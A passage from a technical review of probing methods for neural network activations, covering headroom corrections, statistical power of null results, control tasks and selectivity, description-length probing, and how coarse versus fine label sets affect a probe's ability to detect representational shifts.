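Headroom disappears if the target no longer depends on what the model has to infer, because the floor then rises to the ceiling. It also disappears if the input no longer contains information about what the model has to infer, which lowers the ceiling to the floor.

Garg tested the scale on small transformers trained to do meta-analysis, which combines several studies of one effect. The model receives each study's estimate and its sampling variance σᵢ², the part of the estimate's uncertainty that comes from a limited sample. The best weighting of the studies also depends on how much the true effect varies between them. The model has to infer this heterogeneity, τ². The main probe target was the logarithm of the studies' total precision, Σ 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), and the simple inputs were the sampling variances. Because the data were simulated, Garg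 could compute the exact floor and ceiling.

Garg then switched the same trained models to data in which sampling noise mattered more than heterogeneity. The table gives the results for the largest model.

| Target | Data | Floor | Ceiling | Probe's R² | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total precision | original | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Total precision | changed | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
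| Heterogeneity | original | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Heterogeneity | changed | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.85 |

The raw scores fell sharply, mainly because the new inputs contained less information about the heterogeneity. The activations still held about the same share of the available information. Conditional probing without correcting for this would have suggested a loss. With linear probes, the amount that the activations added beyond the sampling variances fell from 0.58 to 0.31 for the main target, but the headroom had also roughly halved.

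Although the share was stable, the model's prediction error rose 12- to 15-fold on the changed data. On the original data, its error was within 3% of that of an ideal estimator that knows the heterogeneity. On the changed data, it was 2.1 to 2.6 times the ideal estimator's error. Some of that gap is unavoidable for a model that has to infer the heterogeneity, but the probe scores cannot show how much.

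A falling probe score is therefore ambiguous when the data have changed along with the model. The floor and ceiling stay fixed if a researcher runs the same prompts through both versions and the labels describe the prompts, but they may move if the researcher compares live traffic from two months or labels each version's own replies.

Garg also computed floors for published probes of language models, measuring accuracy when the target was a category. Probes for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status had accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98, but a classifier given only short word sequences from the conversation reached 0.92 to 0.98. With floors this high, the probes' accuracy provides almost no evidence that the model represents anything beyond the wording.

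The choice of classes can greatly affect how much a probe reveals. Researchers probed a model trained on the board game Othello, in which discs change colour when the opponent captures them. A linear probe that labelled each square black, white or empty had an accuracy of 0.74, below the baseline of 0.80 achievable by knowing who placed each disc and ignoring captures. With the labels "mine", "theirs" and "empty", a linear probe reached 0.99, while the same baseline gave 0.81. Both label sets have three classes, so the gain came from choosing a distinction that the model represents linearly.

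The share recovered depends on which inputs count as simple and on the estimated ceiling. If the estimated ceiling is too low, the share will be too high. Garg could not estimate the ceiling for most of the published language-model probes and set it to 1, which can only understate the share.

### When a null result is informative

Finer classes are often closer together and have fewer examples, so a probe may fail to tell them apart because the test set is too small. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, calculate when a chance-level score is evidence that there is no difference for the probe to detect. They study probes for demographic attributes such as gender and religion.

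In their model, a fraction α of the texts contain an explicit marker, such as "he" or "she", and the rest are neutral. The marked texts form two normally distributed clusters whose averages are *s* standard deviations apart. The neutral texts form a third cluster halfway between them, with the same spread and no relation to the label. The best possible AUROC is then

α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

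where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The three terms cover pairs in which both, one or neither of the texts is marked.

If the scores are unrelated to the labels, AUROC on a balanced test set of *n* texts varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 1/√(3n). A real signal has to stand out from this noise. For weak signals, the smallest detectable fraction of marked texts is about

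α* ≈ 2.05 (z₁ + z₂) / (s√n)

where z₁ and z₂ are the normal quantiles for the chosen false-positive rate and power (the chance of detecting a real signal). With a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, they add up to 2.49.

When every example in two fine classes is labelled correctly, α is 1 and detection depends on the separation *s* and the number of test examples. With 300 test examples, the best possible AUROC has to reach about 0.58, which requires a separation of 0.3 standard deviations. With 30, it has to reach 0.77, which requires about 1 standard deviation. A probe could classify 69% of examples correctly at that separation, yet the difference between the classes would be only barely detectable. Real probes need a larger separation because they also have to learn the right direction. In Hai and Li's simulations, the fraction of marked texts had to be 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical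 threshold.

The formula for AUROC matched simulated data to within 0.006. Hai and Li also tested it on six language models and four attributes, using sentences built from templates. When every text was marked, AUROC was 1.000 in all 24 combinations of model and attribute, so it did not reflect differences in the estimated separation, which ranged from 8 to 40 standard deviations.

With 30% of the texts marked and 300 texts in total, AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, somewhat below the predicted maximum of 0.755. Adding neutral texts lowers the score from its ceiling, but by itself does little to make the score sensitive to the separation, since the formula gives 0.754 for the smallest measured separation and 0.755 for the largest. The measured scores tended to rise with separation, with a rank correlation of 0.85, probably because widely separated classes are easier to learn from few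 examples. Lowering a saturated score therefore does not replace the need to choose classes that lie closer together.

The test for a signal also needs calibration. Hai and Li ran their whole procedure on random noise and found that cross-validation made AUROC vary by 17 to 31% more than the formula implies. In cross-validation, each part of the data serves in turn as the test set. A test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% produced false positives in 7 to 11% of runs. Multiplying the assumed standard deviation by 1.4 lowered the rate to 2–4%.

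Outside such experiments, neutral texts often do carry label information. A gender probe trained only on marked sentences also ranked "neutral" sentences about professions by the professions' gender stereotypes, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.87. When Hai and Li let the labels of the neutral texts partly follow these stereotypes, AUROC levelled off at 0.64 to 0.69 as markers became rare, instead of falling to 0.5. Counting markers in natural text can therefore underestimate the label information, which makes a chance-level score harder to interpret.

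Hai and Li conclude that researchers should report a null result below the threshold as "underpowered", not "unbiased". Above the threshold, under the model's assumptions, a null result is evidence against a signal of the assumed size for those classes. It doesn't rule out a smaller signal or one that probing with other classes would detect.

Their threshold applies to detecting any signal at all, but a researcher who monitors updates needs to know the smallest change a probe would detect. The researcher can estimate this by planting changes of known size. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to test whether a model saw benchmark questions during training, does this with simulated effects. Its method detected an effect of size 1.5 in 86% of runs in one simulator and 78% in the other, and detected every effect of size 3, but was unreliable below about 1. For a representational shift,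 a researcher could add vectors of increasing length to stored activations, along the difference between two fine classes, and record the shortest one that the probe detects in 80% of trials.

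## Control tasks and selectivity: is the probe reading the model or memorising?

A probe trained on fine classes can score well for the wrong reason. Suppose a researcher trains one to tell flat refusals from refusals that offer some help, and most of the partly helpful refusals in the data are responses to medical questions. The probe can do well by recognising medical questions, even if the activations contain nothing else about how helpful the reply is.

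Linear probes are simple, but they can still memorise a lot. With 3,584 numbers per token, a linear probe can fit any labels on 3,584 examples, provided the examples' activations are linearly independent. Testing on held-out examples exposes this memorisation only if they are unrelated to the training examples. If the same words or topics recur in both sets, memorising improves the test score too.

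### Random labels for each word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They studied ELMo, an early language model that gives each word a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech, using 45 tags that distinguish, for example, singular from plural proper nouns. For comparison, they built a control task with the same 45 tags:

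1. For every distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one tag at random, with each tag as likely as it is in the real data.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence. If "run" draws the adverb tag, every "run" in the training and test sets counts as an adverb.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict these tags.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

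The random tags are unrelated to grammar, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. It can only guess the tags of words that aren't in the training set.

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The hidden layer added almost nothing to the real score but greatly increased the probe's capacity to memorise. With 10 hidden units instead of 1,000, control accuracy fell to 80.6%, while real accuracy was still 97.2%. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, did not lower control accuracy, and the 1,000-unit probe scored 93.4% on the control with it.

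### A difference that near-perfect accuracy hid

Several earlier studies found that probes predict part of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang compared the two layers with each other and with a random-weight network run on ELMo's context-free word vectors. The table gives the results for linear probes, in percent.

| Activations | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
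|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

ELMo's first layer beats its second by 0.6 points on accuracy but trails it by 5.4 on selectivity. All three sets of activations have nearly the same accuracy, and the second layer barely beats an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probes partly rely on recognising individual words, which is easier in the first layer because it is closer to the word vectors.

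Selectivity was higher in the second layer only because control accuracy fell by 6.0 points between the layers, while real accuracy fell by 0.6. This does not mean that the second layer represents part of speech better. The drop in control accuracy shows that individual words are harder to identify in the second layer. Both tasks have 45 labels, but real accuracy was close to saturation and control accuracy was not. The control task was more sensitive because its labels require the probe to distinguish thousands of words, including words with the same part of speech.

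### How the number and balance of classes affect selectivity

The control task has the same labels as the real task, so its chance accuracy also depends on them. If the most common class makes up a share *m* of the examples, a control probe that memorises nothing can score *m* by always guessing that class. A perfect real probe would then have a selectivity of 1 − *m*. With K equally common classes, this limit is 1 − 1/K, which is 0.5 for two classes, 0.75 for four and 0.98 for 45.

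In the first section's table of 100 replies, 90 are refusals both before and after the update, so a perfect refuse-or-comply probe has a selectivity of 0.10 both times. Among the four fine classes, the most common one makes up 80% of replies before the update and 60% after it. The selectivity of a perfect fine probe therefore doubles from 0.20 to 0.40, even though its accuracy does not change.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) shows that comparing selectivity between tasks can be misleading. It reports control probes for three sequence-tracking tasks, with control accuracies of about 0.50, 0.24 and 0.18. A probe with perfect accuracy has a selectivity of only 0.50 on the first task but 0.76 on the second. A transformer probe with 94% accuracy on the third task also has a selectivity of 0.76.

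Class imbalance matters as much as the number of classes. *CHRONOLENS* (Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues, 2026) used language models to trace changes in parliamentary speech in five languages since 1803. Its probes for three kinds of speech act had accuracies of 0.95 to 0.97 but selectivities of only 0.05 to 0.21, because one class made up 84% to 96% of the test examples. The table compares four of the paper's tasks in English. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, is (accuracy − m) / (1 − m), the share of the possible improvement over always guessing the most common class.

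| Task | Classes | Commonest class | Accuracy | Selectivity | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech act | 3 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| Subordinate clauses | 2 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| Tense | 3 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Policy topic | 13 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

Policy topic has by far the highest selectivity, but speech act and tense achieve a larger share of their possible improvement. The rescaling resembles the headroom correction in the previous section, with the most common class as the floor. It doesn't remove every problem with the speech-act probe, since only 16% of the English examples fall outside the main class. Bhatia and colleagues are right to be more cautious about results from their low-selectivity tasks.

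The control probe can also be less accurate than always guessing the most common class. For English speech acts, its accuracy was 0.76, while that guess would have scored 0.84. A probe that fits random labels sometimes predicts rare classes and is usually wrong when it does. Selectivity then exceeds the real probe's improvement over guessing the most common class, and that improvement was only 0.13 here. Researchers should therefore report the most common class's share of the labels along with the real and control accuracies.

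Selectivities are easier to compare when the labels stay the same. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) describes probes that predict the answer to four-option questions from two positions in a vision-language model. Selectivity was above 25 points at the position where the model produces its answer and below 10 points at a position that carries feedback between internal steps. When labels are nested, a researcher can draw random fine labels and merge them into coarse ones the same way the real ones are merged. The coarse and fine control probes then have to memorise the same assignments, although their chance levels still differ.

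### Why a selective probe can still miss a shift

Selectivity guards against false positives, where a probe seems to find a property but has only memorised the labels, but it does not show that the probe would detect a change in the activations. The change in selectivity between two versions of a model is the change in accuracy on the real task minus the change in accuracy on the control task. If control accuracy stays at chance, selectivity changes by the same amount as real-task accuracy.

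In the earlier example with four kinds of reply on one axis, control probes that stayed at chance would score 50% on the two coarse classes and 25% on the four fine ones. The update would then lower coarse selectivity from 49.9 to 49.4 points and fine selectivity from 59.1 to 48.3. These drops are the same as the drops in accuracy, so subtracting the control does not make the coarse probe more sensitive.

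Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, studied two open Pythia models at 19 published training checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they trained new probes for 12 linguistic properties, including a token's overall frequency, along with control probes. The smaller model's predictions came closest to overall token frequencies at step 256 of 143,000, and the larger model's at step 128. The predictions then moved away from those frequencies, but the probes could still decode token frequency about as well as before.

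Wang and colleagues also measured how strongly the gradient of the training loss was concentrated along each probe's directions, compared with those of its control probe. About 45% of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak, and some of the change continued after selectivity had levelled off. This measures what training is pushing on, so it isn't direct evidence of how far the activations moved. The results still show that selectivity can stay level while the model's behaviour and its response to training keep changing. Refitting the probe at every checkpoint makes such stability more likely.

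### Is memorising a fault?

Pimentel and colleagues call it a "false dichotomy" that a probe either reads structure from the activations or learns the task by itself. This follows from their advice, described in the previous section, to use the best-performing probe available. They add that memorising is part of knowing a language, since people have to learn words one by one. Choosing probes for selectivity may therefore favour those that miss real linguistic knowledge.

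They also object to how Hewitt and Liang build the control. In real text, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. This removes the ambiguity that makes context useful, so the best possible solution is a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for new words. If a share *u* of the test words is new and the most common tag covers a share *m* of words, the table's accuracy is 1 − u(1 − m). For example, if *u* is 3% and *m* is 13%, the table scores 97.4% without representing any grammar.

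Hewitt and Liang found that their probe with a hidden layer often mistook singular proper nouns for plural ones, as with "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." They suspected that the probe had combined separate cues for plurals and proper nouns into a distinction that the activations did not support. Pimentel and colleagues reply that this probe was more accurate overall, so a simpler one would mislead researchers more often.

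These are good reasons not to choose a probe by selectivity alone. They matter less to someone looking for a shift, who needs to know how easily a probe can extract the information as well as how much there is. Pimentel and colleagues accept that representations can differ in ease of extraction and call for a rigorous measure of it.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found that two controls can give conflicting results. They compared ordinary probes of GPT-2 with a method that has no separate classifier. This method trains a short sequence of vectors, placed before the input, so that GPT-2 itself outputs the part of speech. They also ran every method on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, where a good probe should fail. The table gives accuracies in percent.

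| Method | Trained model, real task | Trained model, control task | Random model, real task | Random model, control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

On the trained model, prompting has the lowest selectivity, at 19.8 points against 40.8 for the linear probe, which suggests that it memorises the most. On the random model, its accuracy on the real task is barely above the 12.6% achieved by always guessing the most common tag, which suggests that it learns the least by itself. Li and colleagues use the last column to explain this contradiction. All three methods do much worse on the control task when the model's weights are random, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe.

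This is a reason to doubt that control accuracy measures the probe alone. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers is consistent with that doubt, since the same kind of probe scored 71.2% on the control task for one layer and 65.2% for the other. If selectivity changes between two versions of a model, the property could have become easier to read, or individual words could have become harder to recognise. Readers need to see the real and control accuracies separately to tell which happened.

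### Counting bits instead of correct answers

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) addresses memorisation with a different score. A sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels, and the score is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels. A probe shortens the message by predicting the labels, but the message must also include a description of the probe. A probe that has memorised thousands of arbitrary labels takes many bits to describe.

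One way to count this cost, the online code, never transmits the probe's weights. The sender transmits a small first block of labels at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of classes. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to encode the next one, retraining on all the labels sent so far after each block. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

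where t₁ is the size of the first block and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first *i* blocks gives to the correct labels in the next. A regular pattern becomes predictable after a few blocks, which keeps the total low. Arbitrary labels take far more examples to learn.

The other method, the variational code, gives each weight a probability distribution instead of a single value. The code length for the weights is the divergence between these distributions and a prior that both sides agree on beforehand. The total code length is this divergence plus the expected cross-entropy of the labels.

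Voita and Titov applied both methods to Hewitt and Liang's data, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table gives the variational results, where "layer 0" means the word vectors below ELMo's first layer. For comparison, sending the 950,028 training labels without a probe would take about 5,200 kilobits.

| Layer | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Real description length (kilobits) | Control description length (kilobits) |
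|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

At layer 0, selectivity is negative because the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones. The real tags still have a shorter description length, which indicates that they are the more regular pattern. At layer 1, the probe's accuracy is 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, but the description length for the random tags is more than five times as long. The online code gave similar results, and the conclusions held across ten probe designs even though their accuracies varied.

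Description length also separates the two upper layers more clearly than accuracy does. Accuracy on the real tags differs by only 0.2 points, but those tags take 21% more bits in the second layer. By this measure, part of speech is easier to extract from the first layer, as accuracy suggested. The control tags take 30% more bits in the second layer, which fits the explanation that individual words are harder to recognise there.

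The number and balance of classes affect description length too. Voita and Titov report how many times shorter the message is than one that uses log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of classes. With two classes split 90 to 10, knowing only the class frequencies shortens the message by a factor of 2.1, because the entropy is 0.47 bits per label instead of 1. Comparisons of coarse and fine labels are safer when they measure the saving relative to the entropy of each label set.

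### Harder tasks as an alternative

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, point out that the variational score depends on the choice of prior. They prefer to plot each probe's accuracy against its complexity, measured for example by how well the same probe design fits shuffled labels on its training data. The probes that no other probe beats on both measures form a frontier, and the area under it summarises the accuracy achievable from the activations across levels of complexity.

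Their main complaint, however, is about the tasks. A dictionary that ignores context and looks up each word's label from the training data scored 72% to 87% on part of speech in five languages. With simple probes, a code that only identifies the word could therefore look better than the activations of BERT, which reads the whole sentence. The dictionary scored 58% to 68% on labelling the grammatical relation between two given words, which leaves more room for context to improve the score.

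They therefore tried full dependency parsing, in which a probe has to find the word that each word in the sentence depends on. In English, the area under the frontier was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context. BERT also scored higher in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but in Marathi it scored 0.25 and fastText scored 0.27.

This supports using finer tasks, but not only because they have more labels. In the earlier study by Pimentel and colleagues, BERT's advantage over fastText in English was 4.4% of the label entropy for 16 part-of-speech tags and 12.2% for 48 relation labels. Relations have more classes, but they also depend more on context. Splitting part of speech into more tags that one could look up in a dictionary would show little about what BERT adds.

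### Controls for position and other shortcuts

Many recent studies shuffle the labels among individual examples. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 0.332 on shuffled labels in a three-class task, against 0.69 to 0.91 on the real labels. Chance accuracy on shuffled labels suggests that the evaluation procedure is sound, but it is little evidence of whether the probe memorises. In Hewitt and Liang's control, a word has the same random tag in the training and test sets, so a probe can do better on the test set by memorising the tags. When labels are shuffled independently for every example, memorising the training labels doesn't help on the test set.

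A better control keeps the suspected shortcut and removes everything else. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, by Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), the suspected shortcut was an activation's position in the model's written reasoning. They took activations from each step and inserted them into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. A probe then predicted from each activation whether inserting it would produce the correct answer. Across 25 tasks, its AUROC averaged 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B. But activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so the probe might only have been detecting how far along the model was.

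They used two controls. The first gives all activations at the same position one random label, which a probe can predict only by working out the position. The second shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks the link between each label and its activation. For Llama, the control probes averaged an AUROC of 0.62 on the first control and 0.55 on the second, so position contained some information. The real probe scored 0.22 and 0.28 higher, respectively. Against the second control, selectivity was positive for all 50 combinations of task and model, though it was only 0.04 for Qwen on questions about causal judgement.

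Measuring selectivity in AUROC also avoids part of the problem with class balance, because chance is 0.5 whether successful activations are common or rare. For Llama, their share ranged from 4% to 47% across the tasks. The same approach would suit the refusal probe and the medical questions. Shuffling the two kinds of refusal among replies on the same topic would show how well a probe could do by learning only how common each kind is for that topic.

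A probe can also use the wording as a shortcut. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses both shuffled labels and a classifier given only the surface text. It also runs a probe on a random 64-dimensional projection of the activations, to measure how much information survives compression. *Excess Separability* requires the strongest available classifier based on surface differences, because its probes compare two sets of benchmark questions that may differ in style.

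Subtracting a control also adds the control's sampling error. When *Excess Separability* applied its correction to real models, the variation in the correction was 1.3 to 1.56 times the random variation in its significance test. The p-value of its one significant result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 once the test allowed for this. A change in selectivity between two model versions involves four measured accuracies, so detecting a small change requires larger test sets and several random draws of the control labels.

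## Experiments that read the same activations with coarse and fine classes

The most direct way to study granularity is to label one set of activations in different ways, because if the activations change along with the target classes, a researcher can't tell which change altered a probe's score. A handful of studies do this or come close, although none was designed to compare how well coarse and fine classes detect a shift.

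### Two classes or 300

Doimo (2022), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, trained linear probes on the layers of two image classifiers, a vision transformer and ResNet152. The vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them in 24 blocks, much as a language model processes tokens. ResNet152 is a deeper relative of the network that Alain and Bengio probed. Doimo took 300 images from each of 300 categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and used five sixths of them for training. At each layer, Doimo trained one probe to identify the category and another to separate animals from objects.

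In the transformer, the accuracy of the coarse animal-or-object probe levelled off around block 11, while that of the fine 300-class probe kept improving until about block 18. In ResNet152, the coarse probe levelled off around layer 124 and the fine one only after layer 151. Between those points, only the fine probe's accuracy showed that the representations were still changing.

Other measurements confirm that the activations were changing there. Doimo computed the share of each image's 30 nearest neighbours that shared its category. In the transformer, this share was about 0.4 around block 12 and 0.58 by block 15. In ResNet152, it rose from 0.10 at layer 142 to about 0.7 at layer 151, so the network's most abrupt reorganisation came well after the coarse probe had levelled off.

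The finer classes delayed saturation by about seven blocks, but the 300-class probe had still levelled off by block 19 of the transformer. The share of same-category neighbours continued to rise, from 0.58 at that block to 0.75 at the output.

The experiment favours the fine probe in two ways. First, the networks had learned to classify ImageNet images into 1,000 categories, including these 300, so their later layers were changing along the distinctions that the fine probe used. A probe with a different set of 300 classes might have detected much less change. Second, Doimo reports only accuracy. The coarse probe's margin or cross-entropy may have kept changing after block 11, in which case a continuous score would have detected some of the change without the extra classes.

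### Does a network trained on coarse labels keep the fine distinctions?

A fine probe can detect a shift only if the activations still contain the distinction it was trained on. A network trained on coarse labels might have discarded that distinction.

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested this with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They merged the classes into five pairs with little in common, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, on the five merged labels. By the end of training, the last-layer activations seemed to have collapsed into five points. The usual measure of collapse, which compares the variation within each class with the distances between class averages, had fallen close to zero.

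They then tried to recover the ten original classes in three steps:

1. Compress the activations to two dimensions and use a clustering algorithm to split each merged class into two groups.
2. Train a linear probe on the full activations, with the ten groups as its labels.
3. Test the probe against the original ten classes, matching groups to classes in whichever way gives the highest accuracy.

The probe scored over 93%, about as high as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. Choosing the best match explains little of this score, since random groups would have scored only about 50%. The two classes in each pair still formed separate clusters when Yang and colleagues extended training to 1,000 passes through the data.

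The collapse measure missed this structure because it compares the variation inside a merged class with the distance to other merged classes. A linear probe's success depends instead on how far apart the original classes are relative to the variation within each one. Suppose the merged classes lie 10 units apart, while airplanes and dogs, which share a merged class, lie only 0.1 apart. If each kind varies along that direction with a standard deviation of 0.02, a linear probe can still classify 99.4% of them correctly.

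A theoretical result points the other way. Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?*, analysed a simple network that learns from images made of patches. Some patches show a feature common to the whole coarse class, such as the shape of a cat's ears. Others show a feature of one of its *k* subclasses, and the rest are noise. Each subclass feature appears in only about 1/k of the coarse class's images, so training on coarse labels strengthens the network's response to it about *k* times more slowly. Training slows down once the common feature is enough to classify the images. By then the response to the common feature is of order log *d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions in a patch, and the response to a subclass feature is at most of order

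log(d) / k

This shrinks towards zero if *k* grows fast enough with *d*. The network then classifies ordinary images correctly but fails on a substantial share of images that lack the common feature. With fine labels, both features are equally frequent within each class, so the network learns both.

The two results differ mainly in whether the subclasses share a feature. Airplanes and dogs share no obvious feature that would set them apart from the other pairs, so a network has to learn to recognise each of them, even though they have the same label. Yang and colleagues also prove that subclasses stay separate in a simple network, but they assume that the subclass averages are perpendicular, which rules out the shared feature that Hong and colleagues assume.

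Natural categories give an intermediate result. When Yang and colleagues trained a network on the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the subclasses separated only partly. Bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together but stood apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. When the team grouped the 100 classes at random instead, the subclasses separated much better.

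*The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* points to the same condition by comparing networks trained on fine and coarse labels. Training on fine labels never improved accuracy when the coarse task was to separate animals from vehicles, but it consistently helped when the task was to separate cats and trucks from dogs and cars. In the second task, most boundaries between fine classes are also boundaries between coarse classes, while in the first, the network can ignore the boundary between cats and dogs.

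The theory also requires many subclasses, whereas the merged CIFAR-10 classes had two each, and for *k* = 2 the bound gives no reason to expect the fine response to vanish. Hong and colleagues show that the coarse-trained network itself fails on the hard images, but a probe trained on fine labels could still read a weak response by amplifying it, if the noise were weaker still.

Whether the fine structure appears can also depend on the type of network. It appeared in ResNet-18 and in DenseNet, another image classifier, but not in VGG, an older design. Yang and colleagues have no explanation for the exception. Because a coarse-trained model may not keep a fine distinction, a researcher should check that a fine probe works on the original model before relying on it to detect changes.

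### Fewer words in a speech model

Choi and colleagues, whose theorems on accuracy and margins appear earlier, varied the number of classes directly. They gave short recordings of single words to XLS-R, a 24-layer speech model, and trained a linear probe at each layer to identify the word. With 76 words in six languages, the probe's information estimate peaked in the middle layers.

The data-processing inequality implies that the true information about the word cannot rise from one layer to the next, so the rise in the estimate means that the words became easier to separate linearly. The later fall does not mean that the information was lost, because Choi and colleagues recovered more of it from the later layers when they fine-tuned all the layers above the one they were studying, in effect using those layers as a more powerful probe.

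They then kept only the words with at least a minimum number of recordings and raised that minimum step by step. As the rarer words dropped out, the mid-layer peak in the linear probe's curve faded, and most of the difference between middle and late layers disappeared. The curve for fine-tuning hardly changed once they divided the estimate by the label entropy.

This fits the idea that more classes make a probe more sensitive, but dropping the rarer words also removed their activations from the data and left words that were more evenly balanced and had more recordings each. Merging words into groups would have been a cleaner test because it would have kept every recording. A second task also suggests that the number of classes alone doesn't explain the peak. With 99 phonemes (the individual sounds of speech) as classes, the linear probe's curve had no mid-layer peak, even though there were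 more phonemes than words.

### Moving the boundary of "true"

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, always used two classes but changed which statements belonged to each. They collected activations from 16 open language models for statements about city locations, medical treatments and word definitions. Besides true and false statements, the data included two kinds that are neither:

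- **Invented statements**, about things that appear nowhere in the training data, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."
- **Fictional statements**, about things the models have probably read about, such as the city of Bikini Bottom.

The original probe separated true statements from everything else, including some random vectors. Dies and colleagues then moved one group at a time into the "true" class and retrained the probe on the same activations. The table shows how often moving the invented statements flipped the probe's predictions between "true" and "not true". The last column combines all 16 models.

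| Subject | True statements in the data | Invented statements moved | Predictions that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 2,768 | 1,752 | 4.8% |
| Medical treatments | 2,961 | 1,000 | 12.2% |
| Word definitions | 2,469 | 3,500 | 40.6% |

Moving the fictional statements flipped far fewer predictions, just over 1% for cities and treatments and under 10% for definitions. One likely reason is that, in all three subjects, the activations for invented statements were much closer to those for true statements than the fictional ones were. For word definitions, the average distance was 0.33 for invented statements and 1.41 for fictional ones. Moving the invented definitions often turned the probe's weight vector almost perpendicular to its original direction.

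Dies and colleagues conclude that the models' representations of truth are fragile when the content is unfamiliar. They may be right, but the activations never changed, and a probe with new labels is solving a new problem. The mix of examples probably contributes too. The invented definitions outnumbered the true ones, so a probe fitting both groups could reduce its error more by fitting the invented ones. The counts can't fully explain the result, since there were about as many fictional definitions as true ones and moving them had a much smaller effect. Medical treatments also had a higher flip rate than cities, although fewer statements were moved.

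The experiment shows that two probes for "truth" can disagree on 40% of their predictions about the same activations because their training sets label borderline cases differently. A researcher who refits a probe after each model update has to keep those cases in the same class every time, or a change in labelling may look like a change in the model. A third class for statements that are neither true nor false would avoid having to label them as one or the other, but the experiment did not compare two classes with three.

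### What finer classes cost

Splitting the same data into more classes leaves fewer examples in each. Doimo's probes had 75,000 training images, or 250 for each of the 300 categories. In the transformer, where each image has 1,024 activations, the 300-class probe had roughly 307,000 weights to learn. The test set had the remaining 15,000 images, or 50 per category. If a probe is right 80% of the time, its measured accuracy on one category has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, compared with about 0.5 for a coarse class with 7,500 test images. This imprecision matters because small shifts often show up only in the error rates of individual classes.

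*Arbor* (2026), which describes image classifiers trained on a mixture of coarse and fine labels, illustrates how much the shortage can reduce accuracy. One version of the method made a separate estimate for each class from only four to seven fine labels. On three datasets, of cars, birds and aircraft, this version lost 9 to 22 points of accuracy on the classes with fine labels.

Hong and colleagues found a similar limit when they varied the number of classes used to train a network on photographs of species. The final task was to sort the photographs into 11 broad groups. Training first on finer biological classes reduced the error when there were fewer than about 1,000 classes, but the benefit shrank beyond that. Arbitrary classes did not help, and training on random class labels gave the worst results. These networks learned their representations from the labels, whereas a probe reads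 representations that a model has already learned, but a probe also gains nothing from splitting classes in ways its examples cannot support.

Finer labels are also harder to assign. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) asked three professional lexicographers to choose the dictionary sense of 363 words in context. The fine senses came from WordNet, whose distinctions can be very small. For "say", the lexicographers had to choose between expressing something in words, uttering it aloud and stating it as an opinion. Philippov and colleagues then merged similar senses into coarser ones and rescored the same answers.

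| | Fine senses | Coarse senses |
|---|---|---|
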